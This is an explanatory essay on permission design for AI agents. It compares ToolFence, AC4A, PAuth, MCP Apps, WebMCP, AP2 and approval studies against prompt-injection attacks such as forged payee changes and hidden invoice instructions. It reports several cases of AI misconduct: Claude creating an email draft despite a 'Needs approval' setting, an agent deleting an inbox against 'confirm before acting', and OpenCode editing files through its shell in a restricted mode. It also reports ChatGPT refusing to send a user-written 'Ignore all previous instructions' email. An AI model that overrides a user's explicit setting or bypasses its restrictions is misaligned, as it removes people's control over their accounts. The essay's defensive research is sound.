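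Network limits often cover only some of an agent's tools. Cowork's settings for outgoing traffic don't apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. Each of these can carry data out. A search query can include a line from a bank statement, and an email connector can send the whole statement. Restricting the fetching tool to search results and shared addresses prevents an injected instruction from making it open an invented address containing the user's data.

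Blocking all network access is safer but makes the agent less useful. Wang and colleagues describe the isolated container in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as safe but obstructive. For the tax task, the user could split the work between two sessions, one that looks up the current tax rules online without access to any documents, and another that reads the six files with no web access or connectors. If the invoice contained an injected instruction, the agent reading it would have no tool for sending the files to the attacker, though the files would still go to the company that runs the model.

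A more flexible approach is to let the permitted destinations depend on the data. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a system that runs two separate checks before an agent sends anything out. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
allow sending if
    the agent has authority to use this tool on this resource
    and (the recipient is cleared for this data
         or a person has released exactly this data
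            to this recipient, once)
```

The system labels data with its source and sensitivity, and the labels stay attached as the agent works with the data. If the agent copies an income figure from a payslip into an email, the figure keeps the payslip's label. The agent can then send the email only if it has permission to use email and the recipient is cleared to receive payslip data.

In Zhang's tests, none of the 119 actions had an unauthorized effect, and the system didn't wrongly refuse any. But Zhang designed both the system and the tests, and ran few trials with real language models. The system also can't stop an approved recipient from passing the data on.

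Wang and colleagues examined 21 deployed systems and found none that had users label their data, which they attribute partly to how hard such labels are to understand. Zhang's system maintains the labels itself, which removes much of the labeling work, but someone still has to decide which recipients may get which data. A user who chooses six files for a tax return hasn't specified whether the result should go to an accountant, the tax office or nobody.

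## Reading permission from the user's instruction to an agent

A user who gives an agent six files for a tax return also has to type what to do with them. If the system could treat that request as permission, no separate prompt would be necessary. A request such as "Pay Anna £40 for the tickets" specifies an action, a recipient, an amount and a purpose, whereas a click in Overhaul showed only that someone was using the program.

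*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues for reading permission from the user's instruction and compares the typed task to an access control gadget. With OAuth, a bank can ask only whether an agent may transfer money, and can't limit the agent to one transfer of $100 to Bob. Narrower scopes wouldn't solve this, because the bank would need one for every combination of amount and recipient, and some amounts depend on what the agent finds out during the task.

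A gadget has one meaning, which its designers fixed in advance, but software has to work out what a user's sentence means. Some systems compare the agent's actions with values the user wrote. Others translate the request into explicit permissions, or use the user's earlier decisions to predict what they would allow.

### Matching the values the user wrote

A rule that lets an agent use the payment tool doesn't stop an attack that changes only the account number. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, therefore check where each argument came from. (An argument is a value the agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of a payment.)

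Before the agent starts work, a separate language model reads the user's request and a trusted description of each tool. It sees no emails, files or web pages, so instructions hidden there can't influence it. The model writes a list of capabilities, each of which names a tool, the effect it may have, how many times the agent may use it, and a rule for each argument:

- **Attested:** the argument must equal a value from the user's request, or from a trusted record that the system fixed before the task began.
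- **Derived:** the argument must appear in a particular part of the output of a particular tool, which the agent must have used in the current session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because it isn't sensitive.

For the payment to Anna, a capability might look like this:

```
tool: send_money      effect: financial      uses: 1
amount:     attested, 40
recipient:  derived, account number found by the contacts tool
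reference:  free
```

An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks each tool call:

```
allow the call if
    the task has reached the stage this capability is for
    and the tool and its effect match the capability
    and every argument satisfies its rule
    and the capability has at least one use left
```

Suppose the agent looks up Anna in the user's contacts and tries to send £40 to the account it finds. All four conditions hold, so ToolFence reserves the single use and lets the payment through. A second identical payment fails because no uses remain. If an attacker sends an email claiming that Anna has changed banks, and the agent tries to pay the new account, the payment fails because the account number didn't come from the contacts tool.

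However, the user wrote "Anna", not an account number. If the contacts tool returns two people called Anna, either one's number satisfies the rule as Li and colleagues describe it, because both numbers appear in the tool's output. The check confirms where the number came from, but not that it belongs to the Anna the user meant.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks, which plant attacks in different places. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max:

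| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attacks that succeed, no defense | Attacks that succeed, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text the agent reads | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool output and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Many records, over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

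Two other defenses also stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but one of them, CaMeL, completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks and took about eight times as long as ToolFence. All the models tested are well behind current ones, so the figures are more useful for comparing defenses than for estimating today's risk.

The best evidence for matching values comes from tests with parts of ToolFence removed. On ASB with another model, Llama 3.3, turning off the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. ToolFence also has a second language model that can approve a legitimate step missing from the original list, such as searching a cloud drive for a file before attaching it. Without this reviewer, a list made from the request alone was too strict to be useful, and the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack instead of 44.3%, which is worse than with no defense.

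In another test, ToolFence wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from one banking task in which the user's request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from cannot catch this, because the value came from the user.

### Translating the request into permissions

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, start from what the agent wants to reach instead of which tool it uses. An app's developer arranges the app's data in a tree of resource types. A calendar, for example, has years that contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action:

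`Year(2026)::Month(June), read`

This lets the agent read every event in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers January of every year.

When the agent makes a call, a function written by the app's developer determines which permissions the call requires. A second function subtracts the permissions the agent already has, and AC4A allows the call only if none remain. With only the permission above, the agent can't read July's events or add one in June. The same permissions apply when the agent uses a website through a browser, where AC4A covers the forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent sees it.

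Users can create permissions by hand or describe them in a sentence, which a language model translates into permissions. The model can also infer permissions from the user's task or from the agent's plan. If AC4A blocks a call, the mode determines what happens next. In Ask mode, the agent requests the missing permission from the user. In Skip mode, the agent looks for a way around the blocked resource or asks how to proceed. In Infer mode, a model proposes the missing permission and the user confirms it. In YOLO mode, the system adds the permission without asking, and the agent tries again.

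Sharma and Grossman say that YOLO mode provides no security beyond a log. In this mode, the system infers permission from what the agent tried to do, not from what the user wrote. If a prompt injection makes the agent attempt a payment, blocking the payment can lead the system to grant permission for it.

For Anna's £40, a bank might define payees as a resource type, and the model might infer `Payee(Anna), create`. The outcomes then differ from ToolFence's:

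| What the agent tries | ToolFence | AC4A with this permission |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Anna £40 | Allows it | Allows it |
| Pay Anna £400 | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Pay Anna £40 again | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Pay a stranger £40 | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Pay a different Anna £40 | Allows it if the contacts tool returned both | Depends on how the bank identifies payees |

The bank's developer could add exact amounts as another level of the tree, but AC4A can't yet express a limit such as "up to £40". AC4A permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to pay Anna today can still pay her next month.

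The evaluation consists of two demonstrations. In one, an agent could play tic-tac-toe freely but needed permission to read or delete the history of past games. In the other, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the calls it should have blocked, but Sharma and Grossman created the permissions by hand and didn't measure how often a model infers the right ones. They leave that question open and suggest using AC4A to test ways to answer it, including user-driven access control.

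Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, produces much narrower permissions. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it.
2. Each company's server has a language model translate the task into a short program. From this, the server works out which calls to expect. Chase expects one payment to Citi, of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
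3. The agent requests the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, the condition and the division, then makes the payment.

The user never typed "$300", but the user's instruction determines that amount, so PAuth can authorize it without asking. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact payment.

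In Sharma and colleagues' tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and referred all 634 altered calls to the user. But they assumed that every request was unambiguous and that the user had reviewed it carefully before submitting it. PAuth also requires every company involved to run a language model, and each company sees the whole task. If someone asks an agent to pay Anna and book a medical appointment, the bank learns about the appointment.

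### Predicting what the user would allow

An agent also needs data the user didn't mention. For example, booking a flight may require a date of birth and a passport number. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether users would agree to share such details.

The study recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded the answers of two. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about what it could share with which tool. They could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

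The predictor is a language model that receives the user's earlier decisions, some demographic details and the user's attitudes to privacy and AI. It also receives suggestions from a second model, which looks for people who have made similar decisions. Wu and colleagues tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. In 5,244 of these decisions, the participant had agreed to share.

| Method | Share of decisions it predicts | Accuracy |
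|---|---|---|
| Always allow sharing | 100% | 69.3% |
| Predictor without the user's earlier decisions | 100% | 66.9% |
| Predictor with decisions from 1 to 4 requests | 100% | 77.7% |
| Predictor with the full history | 100% | 85.1% |
| Full history, high-confidence predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The first row follows from the counts above. For a new user, the predictor was therefore slightly less accurate than a rule that always shares, but it refused most of the requests people wanted to refuse. The 94.4% figure covers only about a quarter of the decisions. The user would have to make the rest, and about 110 of the roughly 1,960 automatic decisions would still be wrong.

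Accuracy also treats two different errors as equal. With the full history, the predictor withheld 14.8% of the data that people would have shared. The agent may then fail at the task or have to ask, but the user can notice this and correct it. The predictor also shared 15.2% of the data that people would have refused to share. The user may never find out, and can't take back a passport number that a travel tool has already received. Wu and colleagues recognize that a practical system may need to ask more often to make fewer wrong grants.

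The test was also easier than real use because the researchers counted only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of the total on average. In the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, so there was no lasting preference to predict.

A user's past decisions also don't reliably show what the agent needs. When participants mistakenly thought the assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor that matched their decisions perfectly would approve the same unnecessary sharing.

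Given the instruction "Pay Anna £40", the predictor could decide whether to give the payment tool the user's bank details, but it wouldn't check the amount or the recipient. Even the decision about bank details would be difficult, because participants were least willing to allow automatic sharing for finance and disagreed widely about bank account details. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving such data out of automatic predictions.

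Prediction also departs from user-driven access control because it infers permission from what the user did on other occasions and from what similar people did. Unlike with the other methods, the user may have done nothing that refers to the data in question. Prediction suits low-risk details such as film preferences, where people mostly agree and mistakes do little harm, but it can't replace an instruction for a payment.

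### When a request has several meanings

Even "Pay Anna £40 for the tickets" is ambiguous. The user may know two Annas, may owe £40 for each ticket, or may want to pay only once the tickets arrive. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, a user asks an agent to find room on their calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes other events to make room.

Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity and excessive permission are separate problems. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the request is clear, yet OAuth would still let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. This is a good argument for basing permissions on the request when it is clear, but it doesn't help with the many requests that aren't.

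For those, they suggest that the agent restate the task and have the user confirm it. This is still a prompt, but it appears once per task instead of once per call, and it can include details the user left out, such as Anna's surname. Claude Code users paid closer attention to plans than to individual prompts, which is some reason to expect people to read such a summary.

When one meaning of an instruction requires less access than another, the system can grant the lesser access first. "Find room on my calendar" could mean finding a free slot or deleting an event to make one. Both require reading the calendar, so the agent can start with read access and ask before deleting anything. This doesn't work for "Pay Anna" when the user has two contacts named Anna, because neither payment requires less access than the other. The agent has to ask which Anna the user meant.

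An agent sometimes lacks facts it needs to act on even a clear request. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages someone's email and receives a message asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and the user may be the only person who knows which. Analyzing the user's original instruction won't reveal the answer.

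### "Read the file and follow its instructions"

A user can also authorize far more than they intend. If someone tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the file contains an instruction to email the whole folder to a stranger, the user has literally approved the email, which is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler.

An agent could prevent this by ignoring every instruction from outside, but then it could not do ordinary work. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails the user a code and tells them to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent logging in for the user has to follow that instruction.

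PAuth deals with this by treating as unknown anything a language model would have to extract from a file. Suppose the user asks the agent to send their balance to the third address in a contacts file. The email service can't work out the address from the request, so no address matches and the service asks the user. The agent can avoid the interruption by reading the file first and rewriting the task with the address highlighted, for the user to check and sign. By the same logic, "follow its instructions" would let the agent read the file but wouldn't authorize the actions the file describes until the user had seen them.

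ToolFence is more lenient. If the user asks the agent to pay the person named in a particular bill, the agent can take the recipient from the bill, but the bill can't change an amount the user wrote or add another payment. If the bill is forged, the agent will pay the forger, as would a person who trusted the bill.

ToolFence's rule that a file can fill in a value the user left open, but can't add an action, is a sensible compromise. An instruction as open as "follow its instructions" doesn't name any actions, so PAuth's approach of showing the user the resulting list of actions is safer. The list may be long, but it shows what the agent will do.

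### Misleading the model that interprets the request

All of these systems use a language model, which attackers can try to deceive. ToolFence and PAuth keep outside text away from the model that translates the request, so an attacker has to get a value into the request itself, as in the landlord example.

ToolFence's reviewer is more exposed to attack because it judges steps that arise after the agent has read outside material. In the AgentLAB attacks, the attacker spreads instructions over several records so that a malicious step looks like a necessary part of the task. The reviewer sometimes approves permissions that are too broad, and 29.4% of these attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max. Removing the reviewer would prevent these approvals, but the agent would then fail many legitimate tasks.

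A model that infers permission can also cause trouble without an attacker. Michael and Roesner connected the Claude chatbot to a Gmail account and set the draft-creation permission to "Needs approval". When they asked for an email, Claude created the draft without seeking approval, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring it. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of itself is weak evidence, but the log confirms that the approval step was missing. Michael and Roesner reproduced the result at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

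Claude's inference was reasonable, since the user had asked for a draft and an unwanted draft is easy to delete. Under user-driven access control, the request would have been enough without a prompt. But this user had explicitly chosen to approve each draft, and Claude's inference overrode that choice. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so the user couldn't stop Claude from inferring permission without blocking the feature.

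An inferred permission should therefore never override an explicit setting, and the system should show the user when it has inferred one. Otherwise, someone who relies on "Needs approval" doesn't know which actions they will be asked about.

Michael and Roesner also saw the opposite error. They asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", and it refused, citing safety checks. The phrase is typical of prompt injections, but here the user had written it and wanted to send it.

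### Comparing the designs

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions, published between 2024 and early June 2026. In seven, an AI model predicts the permissions from the user's request or other context. In four, a model translates rules the user has described. AC4A is in both groups, so ten of the 21 proposals rely on a model to determine the permissions.

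The survey assessed 21 proposals for three qualities: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and predictable enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. No proposal had all three. Of the twelve that reduced the user's effort, five also had predictable enforcement and two had formal rules. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The omission is serious in systems that infer permissions, because users need a way to correct wrong inferences.

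Janus lets researchers run different permission assistants on the same tasks. Brigham and colleagues built six, which involve the user in different ways, and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input significantly improved privacy and security, while AI help with decisions could reduce the effort involved. No design was best in every situation, and the results depended on whether the simulated users behaved realistically, for example by getting tired of prompts.

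One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the Janus tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not suit a later one. For instance, approving £40 for Anna's tickets doesn't mean the user wants to approve every future payment to Anna. AC4A's lasting permissions carry the same risk. ToolFence avoids it by reusing only the form of an earlier approval and taking the amount and recipient from the new request.

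The users in Janus were simulated, so the tests show how each design would perform if people behaved as the researchers assumed. They can't show whether real people would notice a wrong recipient in a restated task, or how many restated tasks they would read before they stopped paying attention.

Having users write the rules themselves may not be safer. Salerno and colleagues describe research in which user-written policies blocked less overreach by agents than either alternative. A person writing a rule in advance has to imagine what an agent might do wrong, but someone asking an agent to pay Anna £40 only has to know what they want.

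## Approving an agent's messages, payments and deletions in the user's final step

An agent asked to pay Anna £40 can find her account, fill in the payment form and leave the Pay button to the user, who sees the name, account and amount before any money moves. Other actions that are hard to undo can work the same way. The agent can write an email for the user to send, fill a shopping basket for the user to pay for, or move unwanted files into a folder for the user to empty.

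Having the user approve an agent's actions in the final step extends user-driven access control from what the agent reads to what it does. When the user presses Send or Pay, they give permission for the message or basket on the screen.

### A finished draft instead of a prompt

Suppose an agent has written a reply to the user's landlord. It could ask for permission to use its email tool, or it could leave a draft for the user to send.

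| | Prompt: "Allow send_email?" | Send button on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The tool's name, sometimes with the recipient and text | The recipient, subject, text and attachments |
| Effort | One click, whenever the agent reaches this step | One click, plus reading the draft |
| What the click authorizes | One use of the tool, or every later use after "always allow" | This message to this recipient |
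| If a sentence is wrong | The user refuses and explains the problem to the agent | The user corrects the sentence |

A well-designed prompt can show the whole message, which makes asking before sending much more like leaving a draft for the user to send. But an agent that asks already has a tool for sending email, and only the prompt stops it from sending without approval. An agent that leaves drafts doesn't need that tool, so there is no "always allow" setting to widen over time.

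This matters even more for deletions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. If it had only been able to move messages into a folder, the researcher could have moved them back.

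A final step that covers many items is easy to approve carelessly. If an agent puts 300 photos in a folder for deletion, looking at each for two seconds takes ten minutes, while emptying the folder takes two clicks. Many people will empty it without checking. The agent could help by putting the photos it is least sure about first, and the system could keep deleted photos for a month.

Baskets have a similar weakness, because pressing Pay accepts everything in them, including any travel insurance the agent added without being asked. A separate prompt would at least have drawn attention to the insurance, so the basket should mark anything the user didn't request.

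### Panels with tools the agent can't call

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to offer them tools. The program that runs the agent, called the host, passes each tool call to the service. The MCP Apps extension lets a service display an interactive panel inside the conversation. It was announced in January 2026 as MCP's first official extension, with support in Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

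An email service could use the extension to build the final step as follows:

1. The service offers the agent a tool called `write_draft` and links a panel to it.
2. It also creates a tool called `send_draft` and restricts it to the panel with the setting `visibility: ["app"]`.
3. The agent calls `write_draft`, and the host displays the draft in the panel.
4. The user edits the draft and clicks Send. The panel asks the host to call `send_draft`, and the host passes the call to the service.

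*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the extension's specification, requires hosts to leave such a tool off the agent's list. Panels from other services can't call it either. But developers have to choose this setting, because by default both the agent and the panel can call a tool.

In the terms of the 2012 gadget design, the email service is the resource monitor and the agent is the app.

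However, the extension's designers didn't present the setting as a way to obtain consent. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* recommends it for things like form submissions that would otherwise clutter the agent's context. *MCP Apps Patterns* suggests it for changing a quantity in a shopping cart, for example, and for polling, in which a panel checks for updates by itself. A panel can therefore call its tools without a click. Hosts can require the user's approval for these calls but don't have to.

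If the host doesn't check that the user approved an action, the service can't do so instead. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide for Ruby developers, the host is responsible for consent to actions that start in a panel, and the service receives only an ordinary tool call. That call looks the same whether a person clicked Send or the panel's code made the call alone.

The extension also doesn't tie the click to the text on the screen. If the panel sends only the draft's number, and the agent can still edit drafts, the agent could change the message after the user has read it. A careful service would check the version:

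```
send_draft(draft, version_shown):
    if the draft has changed since version_shown:
        refuse, and display the new version
    otherwise:
        send it
```

The specification has been stable since January 26, 2026, and a newer version is in development. The working group that maintains the specification is also responsible for the security model and for tests that check whether hosts follow the rules, according to Model Context Protocol's description of the group.

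### Browser tools that pause for the user

WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. A shop could offer a tool for buying a basket of goods, and the tool could stop to ask the user before charging them. In simplified form:

```
buy(basket):
    answer = requestUserInteraction(
                 display the basket, the total and a Pay button)
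    if the user pressed Pay:
        charge for this basket
```

The tool keeps the same basket in memory while it waits for the user's answer, so a careful shop charges for exactly what it displayed. But the shop writes this code and can leave out the wait. *WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification from April 2026, defines `requestUserInteraction` but marks the browser's steps as "TODO: fill this out". The draft does not require the browser to check that a person answered.

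A box containing only "Confirm purchase?" is an ordinary prompt. The interaction becomes the user's own final step when the shop shows the basket and lets the user change it before paying.

WebMCP is still at an early stage. Chrome for Developers (2026) offers it in a public trial that began with Chrome 149, and warned in October that it might change. In June, the group developing it at the W3C (2026), the main standards body for the web, agreed to request reviews of its design, privacy and security. The group was also moving the proposal from an informal community group to a formal working group.

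In Chrome's version, an embedded page from another company also can't offer tools to the agent unless the outer page allows it, which is similar to the rule for embedding gadgets.

### Signed baskets

A click in a panel or on a website leaves no proof that a bank could check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, adds that proof through mandates, digitally signed records of what the user authorized.

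In the original version, the shop signs the basket, committing itself to the items and the price. The user then reviews the basket on their own device and signs it with a key stored there, which creates a cart mandate. If the agent later changes a quantity or the price, the signature no longer matches the basket. Another record lets the bank and the card network know that an agent took part.

In PAuth, the user signs the task and software works out the payment. With a cart mandate, the user instead approves the finished purchase. Nobody has to interpret the user's words, but the user has to be present at the end to give approval.

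| Design | Status | Where the user completes the action | What ties approval to the exact action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Apps | Stable specification, supported by several hosts | The service's panel inside the chat | The service's own checks, if it has any |
| WebMCP | Draft, in a public Chrome trial | The website | The website's own code |
| AP2 | Published by Google in September 2025; shops and payment companies have to adopt it | A trusted screen on the user's device | A signature on the basket and price |

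### An agent that can press the button itself

All these designs rely on a person to press the final button, but many agents can press buttons too. InfoQ (2026) describes how an agent using a website without WebMCP takes screenshots, locates a button and simulates a mouse click on it. Removing `send_draft` from such an agent's tools achieves little if the agent can see the panel and click Send. The MCP Apps specification doesn't rule this out. In its diagram of a panel in use, Salomon and colleagues label whoever clicks "User / Agent".

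The agent may also be able to bypass the button. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined three coding agents to find out when approval is really necessary. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, they determined whether the agent could bring it about alone or needed approval from the user or an automated reviewer.

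One of the agents, OpenCode, has a planning mode that blocks its usual file-editing tool but leaves the command line available, which the agent can also use to edit files. Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode could reach the same 537 outcomes on its own in planning mode as in its normal building mode.

In the mode where OpenAI's Codex asks for approval, it needed the user for 279 of the 597 possible outcomes. With full access, it could reach all 599 alone, so the prompts made a difference for nearly half of the outcomes. These figures count the outcomes an agent could reach, but they don't measure how often it reaches them or how much harm would follow.

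Access control gadgets and Overhaul accept input only from physical devices. This can still work when an agent runs as a separate program on the user's computer, because the operating system can tell simulated clicks from real mouse clicks. It works less well for an agent built into the browser, because the browser itself delivers clicks to the page. If the agent uses a remote computer, the user's own clicks also arrive over the network, so only the company running that computer can tell them from the agent's.

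Current systems protect some final steps in other ways:

- **A screen that other programs can't operate.** Windows can show its administrator prompt on a separate desktop, where ordinary programs can't click.
- **Something the agent doesn't have.** A payment can require a fingerprint, a face scan or a security key. On recent iPhones, paying with Apple Pay in an app requires a double press of the side button, which software can't fake.
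- **A second device.** The agent fills the basket on a computer, and the user approves the payment on a phone that the agent can't control.
- **Handing over control.** Some agents stop before a purchase or a password and have the user take over.

Handing control to the user is the weakest of these if it depends on the agent's judgment. An agent that ignores "confirm before acting" can also ignore an instruction to stop at the Pay button. The host can enforce the stop instead, but then it has to recognize every payment button on any website.

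A fingerprint shows that a person was present but not what they thought they were approving. So the basket also has to appear on a part of the screen that the agent can't alter, just as an app can't alter the system buttons inside it.

For email, it is safest to give the agent an account that can write drafts but not send them, and to put the Send button in a program the agent can't operate. The system then doesn't have to check whether the user or the agent clicked. This is impractical when the agent's job is to operate the whole screen. In that case, the user needs to approve the email with a fingerprint or on a second device.

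### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan tested how well three forms of approval catch actions that the user never requested. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

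One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance and passed ten of them to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. People in the policy group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

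| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The policy group did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so were still prompted about most of the overreach. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

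Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. The agent asked 31 people in the policy group whether it should phone the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. Many travelers would welcome that call. But participants had stated their preferences before the simulated day began, and when the agent later asked the policy group about 56 overreach actions they had said it should never take, they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds, but these approvals are better evidence than the airport ones that a prompt can get people to accept things they don't want.

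Both actions that read private data were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never". People couldn't know in advance that both actions would be overreach, and "ask" must have seemed the careful choice.

It isn't clear why the policy group approved a larger share of the actions it saw. Its members received prompts only in the categories where they had chosen "ask", so they weren't answering the same questions as the other groups. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group asked to approve every action was still reliable, but the difference from the group with the model reviewer wasn't. Yan added people to the policy group after the initial random assignment, but the original sample gave a similar result. Participants couldn't lose money or messages in the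 study.

The study didn't test actions that users complete themselves. Participants only allowed or refused actions described to them, so the results show the weakness of asking for permission but not that a final step works better. Someone looking at a basket might notice the lounge pass and remove it, or might press Pay because they came to buy a train ticket. An experiment could compare the two approaches by hiding the pass in one group's basket and asking another group about it separately.

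### Steps that are harmless until the last one

Even a user who reads everything on the screen can miss a problem that began earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor.

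The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. Rules that check where each argument came from might also allow the email, because the recipient is correct and the agent created the file during the task. Sending the email is wrong only because of the file's contents.

A Send button on a finished draft doesn't solve this, because the draft shows the attachment's name but not its history. The user could open the file, but they may not think to do so after a long task.

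Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor gives one of three results:

```
unknown     if the record of the file's origins is incomplete
violation   if sending the file breaks the user's restriction
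allowed     otherwise
```

The user doesn't see this result. The approval screen repeats the original restriction word for word, shows the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect, in this case that an attachment made from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement. If the file or recipient changes after approval, the system checks again.

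Eighty volunteers tested four screens, 20 people on each. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
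| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, which supports showing a complete draft or basket instead of a tool's name, but it also doubled the time people needed. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

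Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are harmless, and people stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did.

The monitor was more effective when it blocked actions itself. In tests with two small language models, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 attacks without the monitor and in 13 with it. They completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks with the monitor, down from 214 without it. The monitor caught 86% of multi-step violations when it had a full record, but only 64% when some of the record was missing.

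The system should therefore block clear violations before the user sees a Send button, and ask the user about cases it can't decide. In the invoice example, the monitor could compare the file with a restriction the user had written down. If the user had only assumed that the agent would send totals, the statement about the file's origins would have been the only warning.

### When nobody is there to press Send

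An agent that leaves the last step to the user can't finish while the user is asleep. This delays a single email by a few hours, but the delays add up over a chain of actions. Suppose an agent is booking a trip overnight. The hotel dates depend on the flight, and the message to a friend at the destination depends on the hotel. If the user checks their phone in the morning, at lunch and in the evening, the booking takes a full day, and the fare may have gone up before the user approves the flight.

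Saving all approvals for the end also has drawbacks. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress during a task instead of only at the end. An early check can stop an agent from spending an hour on the wrong flight, but checks during the task interrupt the user and require them to be available more often.

WebMCP mostly avoids the problem by assuming that a user is present. Chrome for Developers says WebMCP tools may work in a browser without a visible window, but are mainly meant for local browsing with a person involved.

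AP2's original version has an intent mandate for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than £80 each, and the agent can buy when it finds a match. The signature covers the limits and not the purchase itself, so the agent might choose bad seats or the wrong night, though the user can lose no more than £160.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterward. If nobody is watching, a countdown only delays the action. A long undo period is more useful, because if an agent clears out a folder at midnight, the user can still restore a file the following week. Sent messages usually have no such undo period, so an agent working overnight should leave its messages as drafts.
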